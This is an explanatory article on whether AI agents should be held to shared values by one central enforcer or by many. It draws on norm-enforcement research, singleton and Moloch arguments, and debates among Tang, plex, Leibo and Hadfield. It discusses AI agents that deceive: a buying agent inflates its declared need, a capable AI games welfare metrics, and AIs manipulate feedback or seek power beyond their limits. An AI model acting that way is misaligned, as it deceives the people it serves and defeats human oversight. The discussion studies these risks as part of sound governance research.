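# Central versus distributed enforcement of shared values among AI systems

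## What is enforced, and who enforces it

Enforcement here means the arrangements that hold many AI systems, or the organisations that build them, to shared values or rules. These systems are mostly *agents*, programs that use a large language model to plan a step, carry it out with software tools, check the result and repeat. Agents from different organisations have begun to interact, and none of those organisations controls them all. Under *central enforcement*, one authority detects breaches of the rules, judges them, and penalises or blocks them for everyone. Under *distributed enforcement*, the parties themselves or several independent bodies do this work.

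### Three buyers and a platform

Suppose three manufacturers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each use an AI agent to buy electronic components. The agents trade on an online platform that Cedar owns. When a chip runs short, the platform divides the supply in proportion to the need each agent declares. The rules require every agent to declare its true need, but Birch's agent declares twice as much.

Most of this exists already. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, reports that agents from the firm Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, who still use human negotiators. It also reports that large retailers run competing pricing agents in a marketplace that Amazon governs. The deceptive tactics it lists include an agent misreporting its need for a scarce resource. Reid and colleagues treat a platform that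 enters its own agents as one more participant. Cedar is therefore a participant on its own platform, and it matters a good deal which tasks it is given.

The four tasks are writing the rule about true need, noticing that Birch's figure is wrong, deciding whether it amounts to a breach, and imposing a consequence on Birch or its agent.

| Job | Central form | Distributed form |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Cedar sets terms for anyone who joins | The three companies negotiate the terms |
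| Detecting breaches | Cedar's software compares declared need with later use | Each agent watches the others and reports |
| Judging them | Cedar's staff decide | The companies vote |
| Carrying out the consequence | Cedar suspends the agent | The other agents each refuse to trade with it |

Each row is a separate choice, so there are sixteen possible arrangements, and most of them are mixtures. The three companies might write the terms together, rely on their agents to report breaches, send disputes to an outside arbitrator and leave suspension to Cedar. Judging is then central, because one arbitrator decides for everyone, but a different body, Cedar, carries out the penalty. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a course for newcomers to the field, describes another mixture, in which a government issues identity numbers to agents and the agents then avoid any counterpart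 that lacks a number or has a bad history. Evidence can also be held centrally or by many parties. Cedar might keep the only log of trades, or the companies might keep a *shared record*, a log of signed actions that every party holds and can verify.

The division of labour comes from research on software agents. *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser et al., 2016) proposed a model that *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin et al., 2024) describes as five roles. A Detector picks out actions that the rules cover. An Evaluator decides whether an action breaks a rule and, using the record of earlier cases, which penalty fits. An Executor applies the penalty, a Controller later checks whether it had any effect, and a Legislator revises the rules in light of that history.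 The Legislator uses the Controller's findings, so the two roles together cover writing and maintaining the rules.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) define an enforcement mechanism as whatever determines how violations are detected and penalised. Mechanisms differ in the data they observe, how they process evidence and the penalties they impose. Some also omit a step. In the simplest mechanism Ye and Steinhardt simulate, agents report one another and the environment removes any reported agent, without anyone judging whether the report is correct. Detection is therefore distributed, while removal is central.

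### Why an agent breaks the rule

Birch's agent can exaggerate without being defective. In a simpler case without Cedar, the agents of Alder and Birch each choose between an honest figure and an inflated one. The payoffs below come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language-model agents in strategic games. *CoopEval* uses them for the *prisoner's dilemma*, the best-known game of this type. Alder's payoff comes first in each cell.

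| | Birch honest | Birch exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder honest** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alder exaggerates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch is honest, Alder gets 3 by exaggerating and 2 by being honest. If Birch exaggerates, Alder gets 1 by exaggerating and nothing by being honest. Alder therefore gets one unit more by exaggerating in either case. Birch faces the same payoffs, so if both agents pursue their own interest, each gets 1, when each would have got 2 if both had been honest. A *social dilemma* is any situation in which each agent gains by defecting, but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. It can involve more than two agents. In a public goods game, for example, any number of players decide how much to contribute to a common pool and then share the proceeds equally, including with those who contributed nothing.

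Groups often respond to a social dilemma with a *norm*, a rule of conduct that the group expects its members to follow and backs with approval or penalties. Norms can be unwritten. The three buyers might have come to expect honest figures from one another long before Cedar wrote the requirement into its terms.

A *sanction* is a penalty that someone imposes on an agent for breaking a rule, such as a fine, a suspension or a bad mark in its trading history. Nardin and colleagues use the word more widely, to include rewards. A guaranteed fine of 2 for exaggerating would turn the 3 in the table into a 1 and the 1 into −1, so an agent would do better by being honest. But someone has to make the effort to impose the fine.

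In a version of the example that includes Cedar again, the platform does no policing. Alder's agent audits Birch's orders, finds the false figure and stops trading with Birch. Alder loses some useful deals and may provoke revenge, but Birch starts behaving honestly. Cedar benefits from the honest market as much as Alder does, without having helped to enforce the rules. This makes Cedar a *second-order free-rider*: it obeys the rules but leaves others to punish offenders. As *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* explains, punishment is itself a collective act, and those who cooperate without punishing do better than those who do both. The label can apply even to agents that never break a rule. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a player that always cooperates, even with a cheat.

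### Preventing a breach and answering it

Sanctions follow a breach, whereas *prevention* makes the forbidden action impossible, as when the platform rejects any order above a company's quota. Researchers who build societies of software agents call prevention *regimentation* and reserve *enforcement* for detecting a breach and responding to it. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) and *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) both make this distinction. The phrase "central enforcement" has a wider sense that includes prevention. *Institutional AI* (2026), which applies the older vocabulary to language-model agents, lists a further activity called *meta-governance*, which means revising the norms when the system as a whole goes wrong. In the market of the three buyers, whoever writes the rules would do this.

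*Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Latin for "where there is law, there is sanction"; Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2007) uses chess to show how the same rules can be enforced in different ways. A chess program that accepts only legal moves makes it impossible to move a rook diagonally, so for the player the rule is a fact about the game. If players can instead move the pieces freely under a flawless automatic referee, illegal moves become possible, and a player might make one to distract the opponent, but the referee always responds. In a live tournament, the referee can miss an illegal move, so the organisers may need a committee to annul games the referee got wrong. The rules are the same in all three settings, but what the players can do and what they have to trust are different.

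Responding to breaches requires further rules. *Check norms* oblige someone to look for breaches, and *reaction norms* oblige someone to act on what they find. The people or programs under these obligations can also fail, so someone has to watch them too. According to Grossi and colleagues, this series ends only at a level where violations are impossible or at one where they go unpunished, as with a supreme court. They expected electronic institutions to need only one level because the designer would program the enforcer, but noted in a footnote that this might not hold if institutions hired outside agents as enforcers. Ye and Steinhardt study a similar setting, in which the platform relies on reports from agents that compete with those they accuse.

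Prevention has its own limits. Cedar's platform can reject an order for ten thousand chips, but it cannot reject a false statement about need unless it already has the correct information. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* notes that when a rule concerns a physical state, a system can block a command that breaks the rule but cannot prevent the forbidden state. A building may get too cold even if its controller refuses to switch the heating off. Prevention can also be inconvenient. Grossi and colleagues observe that a postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by making every courier wait while the customer opens the parcel.

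Who enforces norms and how they do it are separate choices, though older systems often paired central authority with prevention and distributed policing with sanctions. Yan and colleagues list three approaches: institutional, with a single authority; social, in which some of the agents police others; and self-enforcement, in which each agent keeps itself to the norms. Any of them can work by prevention or by penalties. In AMELI, a software framework for electronic institutions, the institution pairs every agent with a "governor" that lets only permitted actions through. Agents of a design called NoA discard any of their own actions that would violate a norm they have adopted.

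Systems also differ in who does the monitoring. Some leave it to the agents in a transaction or to bystanders, and others give it to one institutional monitor. Because a single monitor becomes a bottleneck, some systems divide the institution's monitoring among several components. Engineers call this design distributed, but authority is still central if one owner runs all the components.

A *mediator* is a third party that agents may hand a decision to. It acts on a plan that everyone knows in advance, and it does not fit neatly under prevention or punishment. Tewolde and colleagues compare it to a navigation system that routes drivers who choose to use it.

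### Holding a value and obeying a rule

*Shared values* are goals or principles that all the agents hold or that others hold them to. An agent may declare its true need because dealing honestly is one of its own goals, or because it expects to lose by lying. An agent that only obeys a common rule may not care about what the rule protects. While monitoring works, this agent is hard to distinguish from one that holds the value itself. Their behavior differs when monitoring lapses, when the fine is smaller than the gain, or when a case arises that the rule's author did not foresee.

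An enforcer cannot easily see the difference. Grossi and colleagues write that institutions have no access to agents' internal states, and so cannot remove a conflict between an agent's goals and the institution's norms. They can act only on conduct. Anyone who wants to enforce a value therefore has to turn it into rules about conduct first, and such rules contain words that need interpreting, such as "personal data", an example Grossi and colleagues give. "True need" is no easier to interpret, because it is unclear whether it includes a reserve against next month's shortage.

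Whoever trains or instructs an agent can try to give it a shared value directly. Tewolde and colleagues describe attempts to make language models cooperative by instructing them to take on a prosocial character or by training them further on moral decisions. These methods depend on a user or developer who wants a cooperative agent and makes the effort to produce one. Tewolde and colleagues instead pursue a "morality-agnostic" approach, which changes the game so that even a selfish agent does best by cooperating.

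### Agents, developers and the world

The question of who enforces shared values applies to the companies that build AI systems as well as to the systems, because the companies have interests of their own. Reid and colleagues, for example, call the preservation of readable reasoning a collective action problem for AI vendors and agent developers. Current agents reason in language that people can read, which helps humans oversee them, but further training for performance may make that reasoning impossible to follow. Each vendor or developer might want all reasoning to stay readable and still be tempted to give up some readability for a better product. An agreement among them would need the same four jobs: someone to write the standard, test the models, rule on doubtful cases and impose a consequence.

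A company has money and customers to lose, but, as Reid and colleagues note, dismissal and legal liability do not deter an agent whose identity may soon disappear. Enforcement can also be distributed among developers but central among their agents, or the reverse. A group of developers might agree as equals to put all their agents under one monitor, or a single dominant developer might release agents that police one another.

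How much central authority is available depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents governed by one organisation, agents of several organisations under an agreed framework (as with Alder, Birch and Cedar), and agents in open environments with no governing body. Any order in open environments comes from *polycentric governance*, in which several centres of decision overlap and none controls the rest.

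At the largest scale, the question concerns the whole world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Some writers argue that only a singleton could hold every powerful agent to shared values. In a *multipolar world*, several independent powers, human or AI, coexist with none above them. *Lock-in* is a state in which values or institutions have become so stable that nobody can change them, even if nobody still thinks they are right.

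## The argument that shared values need one enforcer at the top

The argument for a single enforcer is that when several powers compete with no authority above them, a value that requires sacrifice will tend to disappear, even if most of the competitors hold it. On this view, only an agency at the highest level can force every competitor to make that sacrifice.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gives the single agency at the top two powers. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a *superintelligence* (a machine far more capable than any human) that nobody could thwart could all qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

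Some singletons would rely on distributed enforcement, since two of Bostrom's examples of a singleton have no ruler. In one, all advanced individuals and cultures come to share much the same values, and together they count as an "agency" in a broad sense. In the other, a moral code tells its followers to favour one another over outsiders. Once enough agents follow the code and can check on each other, outsiders do better by joining, and eventually everyone may join. Bostrom (1998) had already explained in an email that a singleton could contain many independent minds and that the idea had more to do with global efficiency.

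All singletons can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's examples include arms races and a race to colonise space that uses up the resources the racers wanted. Another is evolution among competing agents, which could lead to a terrible world. A singleton might avert this by changing which kinds of agent thrive. Bostrom also thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, but that doesn't mean it would be good. A bad one would ruin a whole civilisation at once, perhaps permanently.

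### How competition removes a value

*Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (2014), gives the fullest account of the mechanism. Alexander imagines rats on an island with so much food that they have time to make art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. A group that gives up art to forage loses slightly fewer members in each generation, and after a while no rat makes art. Any group that tries to revive it dies out. Similarly, the owners of rival garment factories may all want to pay their workers more, but any owner who does it alone has to charge more and goes bankrupt.

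For AI systems, the argument runs like this:

1. Several systems compete for money, computing power and influence, and nobody above them sets limits.
2. Some of them spend part of their income on something that brings no competitive return, such as human welfare.
3. The others reinvest that part, so they grow faster.
4. The others therefore hold a growing share of all resources, and have a growing say in what happens.
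5. The systems that spend on welfare can carry on and see their share dwindle, or they can stop. Either way, less and less of the world's resources goes to welfare.
6. No system can prevent this by changing only its own conduct. Something has to make neglecting welfare at least as costly as providing it.

Suppose that the resources of systems that spend on human welfare grow by 8% per period, those of other systems grow by 10%, and each group starts with half of the total. After *t* periods, the first group has (1.08/1.10)^*t* times as much as the second. That ratio is about 0.16 after 100 periods, so the first group then holds 14% of all resources. A penalty on the second group changes this result.

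| Periods | First group's share, no penalty | First group's share, penalty of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 29% | 61% |
| 100 | 14% | 72% |
| 250 | 1% | 91% |

A penalty of exactly two points would leave the shares unchanged, and a larger one would reverse the trend. The penalty does not have to be severe, but it has to continue for as long as neglect would otherwise have the advantage.

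The example assumes that the cost difference lasts, but it may not, because caring for people can be profitable. Alexander points out that a coffee plantation has to grow coffee that customers will buy and offer wages that workers will accept, so competition protects some of what both groups value. If customers' preference for considerate AI systems added two points of growth, no penalty would be necessary. Alexander calls this protection fragile because the workers lose it once a robot can pick coffee more cheaply.

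The example also assumes that growth continues indefinitely. If it stopped after 50 periods and the shares then stayed constant, the first group would keep 29%, enough to do a great deal. The first group can also grow richer while its share falls. At 8% growth per period, it would be about 2,200 times richer after 100 periods, so its spending on welfare could rise throughout. It loses in absolute terms when the groups compete for a fixed resource, as the rats do for food, or when the larger group uses its power to take what the smaller one has.

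The third assumption is that nobody penalises neglect. Agents with even a little concern for others might penalise it, or might not neglect welfare in the first place. The blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that the outcome may change if agents are only 95% selfish. An agent that gives others' interests 5% of the weight in its decisions and its own 95% will refrain from an act if others' total loss is more than 19 times its own gain. That rules out many kinds of pollution, but not exaggeration by the two buying agents in the earlier payoff table, where an agent that exaggerates gains 1 and the other loses 2. Slight concern for others is an even weaker answer to selection, which does not depend on the average motive. If a few systems have no concern for others and grow faster, they come to dominate however kind the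 rest are.

Alexander lists four things that have so far kept competition from destroying everything people value: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. Alexander expects technology to wear away the first three. Coordination works only if those who coordinate hold most of the force, and a superintelligence would have more force than everyone else combined. A well-run country that forbade dangerous technologies would still face competitors outside its borders. Alexander concludes that human values need a "Gardener" over the entire universe, a superintelligence that shares those values and can suppress all competition.

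Before reaching this conclusion, Alexander considers monarchy, on the theory that a monarch has already won every competition and so is free of competitive pressure. This theory is historically weak, because monarchs depend on generals and officials and must keep them loyal or lose the throne. Alexander accepts that organisations are made up of people competing for jobs and status, and that absolute power brings the risk of a ruler like Stalin. A superintelligence that needed no human supporters would avoid the problem of internal competition, but the risk from a bad ruler would be worse.

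### What a single authority would enforce

If one superintelligence did have that much power, somebody would have to decide what it should enforce. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, supposes that one project builds a superintelligence before anyone else and proposes what its builders should have it do. He does not argue there that the world needs a single enforcer.

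In Yudkowsky's example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. To *extrapolate* a volition is to work out what someone would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the person they wish to be. The AI would do this for all of humanity, taking account of how people would influence one another as they matured. It would then act where the results *cohere*, meaning that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few strongly disagree. Unlike in a majority vote, a firm, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a slight and confused one held by 60%.

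Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky wanted the system to be cautious about saying yes and to "listen carefully for 'no'". The essay also describes a pleasant world in which the AI maintains a few background rules, simple enough for anyone to learn, and does not manage individual lives. Yudkowsky soon reclassified these features as guesses about what people might choose. The first version of the system was only an *initial dynamic*, a procedure for finding out what humanity would want in its place. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the system was to fail visibly and safely.

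This proposal divides the four jobs among different parties. The rules come from everyone's wishes, although nobody votes, and a single machine works out the rules and puts them into effect. The programmers keep one large power, that of defining extrapolation. The proposal depends on people's extrapolated wishes converging, and critics doubt they will.

Yudkowsky rejects following each individual's volition separately as a starting point because it could not be undone. A collective procedure can decide to hand power to individuals, but an individual one offers no way to revise the rules for who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect each other, so the programmers would have to get these rules right the first time. A collective procedure does, however, allow a majority to be cruel. Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the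 other 20%, but declines to write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic because he expects to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. Instead, a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the system off. The minority's only protection would then be one person's veto, which could be used only before the system started.

### Tang and plex on whether the top level must punish

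In October 2025, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, discussed the selection argument with an AI safety researcher who goes by plex. Tang hoped that communities and their AI systems could grow into a stable cooperative order from below. According to plex, such an order would fail unless something at the top punished defectors.

The first reason plex gave was that power builds on itself. A more capable agent sees further ahead and can steer towards a position from which it can steer better. If human-level and vastly superhuman agents coexisted, humans would soon lose their influence. Tang suggested that larger agents might absorb smaller ones, as cells once absorbed the ancestors of mitochondria, and that the smaller ones would keep a kind of agency inside. But plex expected the larger agents to keep competing, and those that discarded their human parts to win.

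Tang and plex tested this argument on the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels where superintelligent "Minds" run starships and look after the humans aboard. Tang asked whether people today would reject such a future, but plex considered it a fairly successful utopia and credited the Minds' shared values: if one Mind did something repulsive, the others would unite to stop it. If the Minds were only out for themselves, plex argued, those that used the fewest resources on humans would gradually win. If a rule required every ship to carry 100,000 conscious humans, the Minds would meet it with as few resources as possible. The other Minds might well notice, but they would have no unified system for punishing the offender. Tang agreed that a community with good internal government would lose to an aggressor that nobody could punish.

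Tang proposed building up in stages instead. People would first learn to control the AI they already have, such as the recommendation systems that choose what they see online. They would then use these systems to help communities cooperate, and the communities would create "Kamis", local AI stewards that each care only about their own community. In reply, plex argued that such a steward would not stay local, because a fairly powerful system with some control over its own development tends to become more powerful. One group failing to notice this, or ignoring it, would be enough to cause disaster.

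Tang thought financial incentives could help keep AI systems bounded. If investors knew that steerable, limited AI gave better returns, unlimited AI would come to look as irresponsible as making Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. plex disagreed, arguing that companies would profit more from AI with fewer limits, up to the point of catastrophe. plex also said that Freon manufacturers had reasonably good replacements and that giving it up cost them little. Tang pointed out that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out such chemicals, committed governments before the alternatives were economically viable at scale, and that its deadlines forced companies to develop them. This answers plex's point about replacements, but not the other objection, that the world has never held back a technology of comparable economic and strategic importance.

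They also disagreed about how many competitors have to comply. Tang proposed establishing a norm first among communities that could defend themselves, then having the larger players impose it where attackers had the advantage. But plex objected that defection comes in degrees. A company can move a little further towards unlimited AI than its rivals, and finding out how far it has gone takes much more effort than hiding it. Many small, convenient decisions to hand control to AI could add up to the same result without any plot. Tang suggested publishing measures of what people want and how they are faring, such as levels of polarisation, so that everyone would see when AI systems diverged from human preferences. In reply, plex said this would delay the problem, but a capable enough AI could make the figures look good while people's lives got worse.

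Tang relied on *subsidiarity*, the principle that the smallest competent level should settle a question. Moral problems are far easier within one community than for the whole world, and communities can settle what remains at the next level up, "but never at the very top level". But plex worried that every local decision might look good while the whole system went wrong, like a body with cancer.

The disagreement depends on whether AI systems drift towards seeking power in every respect that is not held fixed. If they do, making the world harder to wreck only delays the outcome. If limited systems can stay limited, Tang's stages might work. Tang and plex did not settle this, but they agreed on a goal, which plex described as a stable system at the top that stops very bad things and leaves room for "flourishing agency" within it. Both also said that a civilisation would have succeeded if it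 could recognise that the next step was unsafe and not take it. Afterwards, plex still expected powerful AI to require a general theory of alignment, but endorsed Tang's work on coordination as a way to make success more likely.

### Value handshakes

In plex's reading, the Culture has something like a *value handshake*, in which several AIs agree to merge their values or guarantee one another's, so that they act as one enforcer without a ruler.

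Suppose two AIs want to use 100 units of resources for different purposes. A war would destroy 20 units, and the first AI would have a 60% chance of winning the remaining 80. On average, the first AI would get 48 units from fighting and the second would get 32. If they agree to pursue both purposes and divide the resources 60 to 40, each does better than by fighting. They could build a joint successor with both goals, or stay separate and promise to act together against whichever of them breaks the agreement.

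A merger and a mutual guarantee need different kinds of enforcement. A merger makes later betrayal impossible as long as the successor keeps its goals. It is most vulnerable while the AIs are merging, when each has to be sure that the other has handed over all its resources and that the successor has the agreed goals. A mutual guarantee leaves the AIs able to defect, so they have to keep watching each other and stay willing to fight. With only two AIs, the guarantee can fail because one becomes much stronger. With many, a defector faces all the others together, as in the Culture.

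In either form, each AI's bargaining power depends on its strength. The weights in the example are 60 and 40 because those are the odds in a war. People who would have no chance in such a war have nothing to bargain with, so a handshake can protect human welfare against competition only if some of the AIs already value it.

### A single agency or reliable punishment

The selection argument depends on whether the penalty for neglecting the shared value reliably exceeds the benefit, not on who imposes it. Alexander gives an everyday example in which either central or distributed enforcement could work. Students who compete for grades have a reason to cheat, but the school can punish cheats and other students can shun them.

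A central authority can tax everyone to fund enforcement, whereas volunteers must use their own resources. Suppose that half of the welfare-spending systems give up one percentage point of growth to police the others, so that they grow by 7% per period while the free-riders grow by 8%. After 100 periods, the enforcers' share of the group's resources falls from half to about 28%. Selection therefore works against voluntary enforcers just as it works against kindness, unless they also penalise free-riders or find another way to share the burden.

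Detection is a problem for both arrangements. If an enforcer catches only one offender in ten in each period, the penalty has to exceed 20 points to offset a two-point advantage on average. plex expects concealment to be much easier than detection, which would make penalties a weaker deterrent for any enforcer that relies on them, including a single one at the top. A central authority can pool evidence from everywhere, but local parties may notice things it misses.

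Bostrom's moral code shows how a penalty could work without a central enforcer. Suppose followers of the code spend two points of growth on welfare but gain up to five points by trading with each other on good terms, in proportion to their share of all resources. If they hold half of all resources, they gain 2.5 points, which is more than they spend, so the code spreads. If they hold only 30%, they gain 1.5 points and the code dies out. In this example, distributed enforcement works only once followers hold more than 40% of resources. A central enforcer faces a threshold too, because it needs enough force to overcome resistance before it can penalise anyone.

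The selection argument supports a single agency most strongly when one defection could be decisive. A penalty of three points per period is useless against a system that can seize control within one period. Someone has to stop such a system beforehand, and everywhere, because Alexander's walled garden fails if competitors outside it remain free. One authority with worldwide reach could do this, and so could several if each controlled something the system needed and all of them refused to supply it. But that arrangement fails if any one of them agrees to supply the system, whereas a single authority has to be right about the danger only once.

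When no single defection is decisive, the argument shows that all serious competitors must face dependable penalties, but not that one body has to impose them. Under Bostrom's broad definition, an arrangement without a single enforcer would still count as a singleton if it could defend itself and control the main features of its domain. Readers can therefore easily take the conclusion to require more centralisation than the premises support.

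Reliable penalties do not guarantee good rules either. Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill any person who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. All the citizens hate this, but each obeys for fear of the others, so the rules are perfectly enforced without a ruler. A dictator who disliked the shocks could quickly abolish them.

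## The argument for many enforcers among agents that disagree

A single enforcer needs a single set of values, and people have never agreed on one. Yudkowsky hoped to get around this by working out what humanity would want after long reflection. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, doubt that reflection would produce agreement, and ask how people and AI systems could live together without it. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but the paper presents their own opinions, not the company's.

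### Stability without agreement

Leibo and colleagues define the *Axiom of Rational Convergence* as the premise that reasoners with enough time, information and ability, free from bias and coercion, would all arrive at one correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They compare it to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. Keeping that assumption gives the geometry of a plane, and replacing it gives the geometry of a curved surface. Both are consistent, and the choice depends on what one wants to describe. Leibo and colleagues think a theory of AI safety can likewise do without convergence, and will describe human societies better without it.

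Their first reason is that disagreements last a long time. Christians believe in an indivisible soul, and Buddhists deny that there is one. Some societies think a fair division is an equal one, while others go by need, effort or rank. Leibo and colleagues cite research suggesting that such disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. Nobody has tested whether an ideal debate would resolve them, but the debaters would first have to agree on what makes an argument good. Some people want evidence from experiments, while others want scripture or the judgment of elders.

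The values that everyone already shares are also hard to identify. The philosopher Michael Walzer distinguishes *thin* morality, a few abstract principles that apply across cultures, from *thick* morality, the detailed code of one culture. Children learn both together, and adults often punish a breach of an arbitrary rule much as they punish a breach of a vital one, so people cannot easily tell which of their rules are universal. Developers who try to give an AI only the universal rules will probably include some of their own culture's rules without noticing.

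Yet societies hold together. Legislators who disagree about nearly everything still follow the rules of debate. Leibo and colleagues credit conventions, sanctions and institutions for this, and compare them to the stitches in a patchwork quilt, an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty. People can follow a rule without sharing the value behind it. They may fear the state, profit from the arrangement, be used to it, or accept a court's authority even when they lose.

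Leibo and colleagues expect that some humans will seek power, and that some AI systems will too, whatever their designers do. They think the main danger is that one agent, or one close coalition, will gain overwhelming power. They therefore want several centres of authority that can monitor and sanction powerful agents.

If people will always disagree, that is a reason not to impose one set of rules on all of them. It is not by itself a reason to have many enforcers, because one body could enforce different rules in different places. Cedar's platform, for example, could let each group of traders write its own terms and still do all the detecting, judging and suspending. The case for distributing those three jobs rests on the danger of concentrated power. One of the paper's examples even supports central enforcement despite disagreement. After *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling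 against segregated schools, the American federal government enforced desegregation on communities that opposed it.

### Four principles for AI systems

The alternative that Leibo and colleagues propose is the *appropriateness framework*. It treats an AI's failures as behaviour that does not suit the setting, instead of as departures from universal human values. A mildly offensive joke may be acceptable from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a technical support assistant, even if the same model runs both. The framework has four principles:

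- **Contextual grounding:** The system gets the information about its setting that a person would have, such as the place, the roles of the people present and local customs. A system that cannot tell a library from a casino has to behave acceptably in both, which makes it bland.
- **Community customization:** Each community shapes the norms of the AI systems it uses, within limits set by the wider society.
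- **Continual adaptation:** The system keeps learning from approval and disapproval after its release, because norms change.
- **Polycentric governance:** Users, app developers, platforms and regulators each decide some questions, and their areas of authority overlap.

Under these principles, many parties write the rules, and anyone who gives feedback becomes a minor enforcer. But some enforcement can remain central. Leibo and colleagues suggest that many specialised systems could branch off from one general model, whose provider would maintain basic safety guardrails. The provider would be the central enforcer of those guardrails for everyone who builds on its model.

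A capable AI might learn to manipulate the feedback or ignore it. Leibo and colleagues answer that feedback should come through decentralised mechanisms that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them. This answer describes what the mechanisms should achieve but not how to build them.

They apply the same reasoning to the risk that AI causes human extinction. Nearly everyone can support preventing extinction in the abstract, but a concrete plan has to settle who bears the burden and which parts of human life must survive. Countries and companies may each wait for others to join, so the plan never starts. If it starts, each has a reason to benefit from the safety while leaving the burden to the rest. An enforcer could penalise the free-riders, but someone would have to agree to set it up.

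### Free parameters and atrocities

When Leibo and colleagues posted a version of the argument on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, one reader denied that people in the field rely on any such axiom. The reader argued that a rational agent can have any values at all, and that different people have different ones. On this reading, Coherent Extrapolated Volition acts only where human wishes already cohere and imposes nothing.

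The authors' side replied that norms and institutions produce values, so values are not free parameters. Someone who grows up with rock music at home and goes to concerts with friends comes to think "I am a person who likes rock", and then chooses it. The people who look for coherent wishes have also absorbed a culture, and they would judge coherence by its standards. To outsiders, the result would look like imposition. The authors' side conceded that this is a problem for any practical version of the idea and not for the abstract concept, but added that the concept has no effect until someone puts it into practice.

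If norms produce preferences, however, whoever controls the norms can also make a community approve of them. The community's contentment with its enforcer is then weak evidence that the enforcer is good. Another reader thought that the theory left out biology. Hunters can watch a herd for years without adopting its norms, because humans have no inborn tendency to do so. An AI would also need some disposition to adopt human norms, which its training would have to supply.

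A third objection, a moral one, was that some practices are atrocities, and this reader felt that one should oppose a community that considers them essential to its culture, not compromise with it. The paper leaves room for some firm prohibitions. Leibo and colleagues mention the widespread condemnation of war crimes, which they regard as a principle that plural societies defend because it protects coexistence, not as a timeless truth. That reasoning works for atrocities that threaten peace between communities, but less well for cruelty that a community inflicts on its own members, which may never disturb anyone outside.

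### Hadfield on following norms as they change

Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar at Johns Hopkins University, also holds that values come from social life. "Human values are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium," she says in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. An equilibrium here is a pattern of behaviour that lasts because each person expects the others to continue it.

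In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) criticised two common ways of giving an AI values. Developers can train a model on which of two answers people prefer, or train it to follow a written constitution. Both methods record norms at one moment, but norms can change quickly, as those on wearing masks did during the COVID pandemic. A constitution also uses general terms such as "due process", which give little guidance without courts to interpret them. Hadfield gives the example of a worker who is paid by the box to carry boxes across a room. If a vase appears in the way, a robot trained on the same reward knocks it over, but the worker walks around it after imagining how the employer, the law and the neighbours would react to a broken vase.

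The robot lacks *normative competence*, which *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) defines as the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust. The paper distinguishes this from *normative compliance*, keeping to the norms even when nobody is likely to punish a breach. An agent with competence but not compliance would be good at finding rules it could safely break.

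Hadfield and colleagues want AI agents to help with enforcement too. A retailer's purchasing agent might refuse to deal with a supplier that ignores court orders, as a human buyer might. If AI agents replaced human buyers and did not do this, suppliers would have less reason to obey the law. Even a state relies on such voluntary cooperation, since a law has little effect if the police will not arrest anyone and judges will not rule. But enforcers have to punish the same things, so a community needs one shared source of judgments, such as a body with citizen juries that agents could consult as cases arose. Judging is then central within each community, while many parties carry out the penalties.

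A member of Hadfield's audience worried that institutions full of AI agents would depend less on people and drift from what people want. Hadfield replied that an AI can be aligned with human institutions without taking part in them as a juror, judge or voter, and that humans still have to choose how much to let it take part. But agents that boycott suppliers would already be taking part, doing a job that people can refuse to do when an institution goes wrong.

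Current models may also be poor at inferring norms. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield co-wrote, placed the small model Gemma-3 4B as a newcomer with two established agents discussing difficult exam questions. The established agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed an arbitrary rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise they replied "No response." The newcomer had to work out the rule by watching and taking part.

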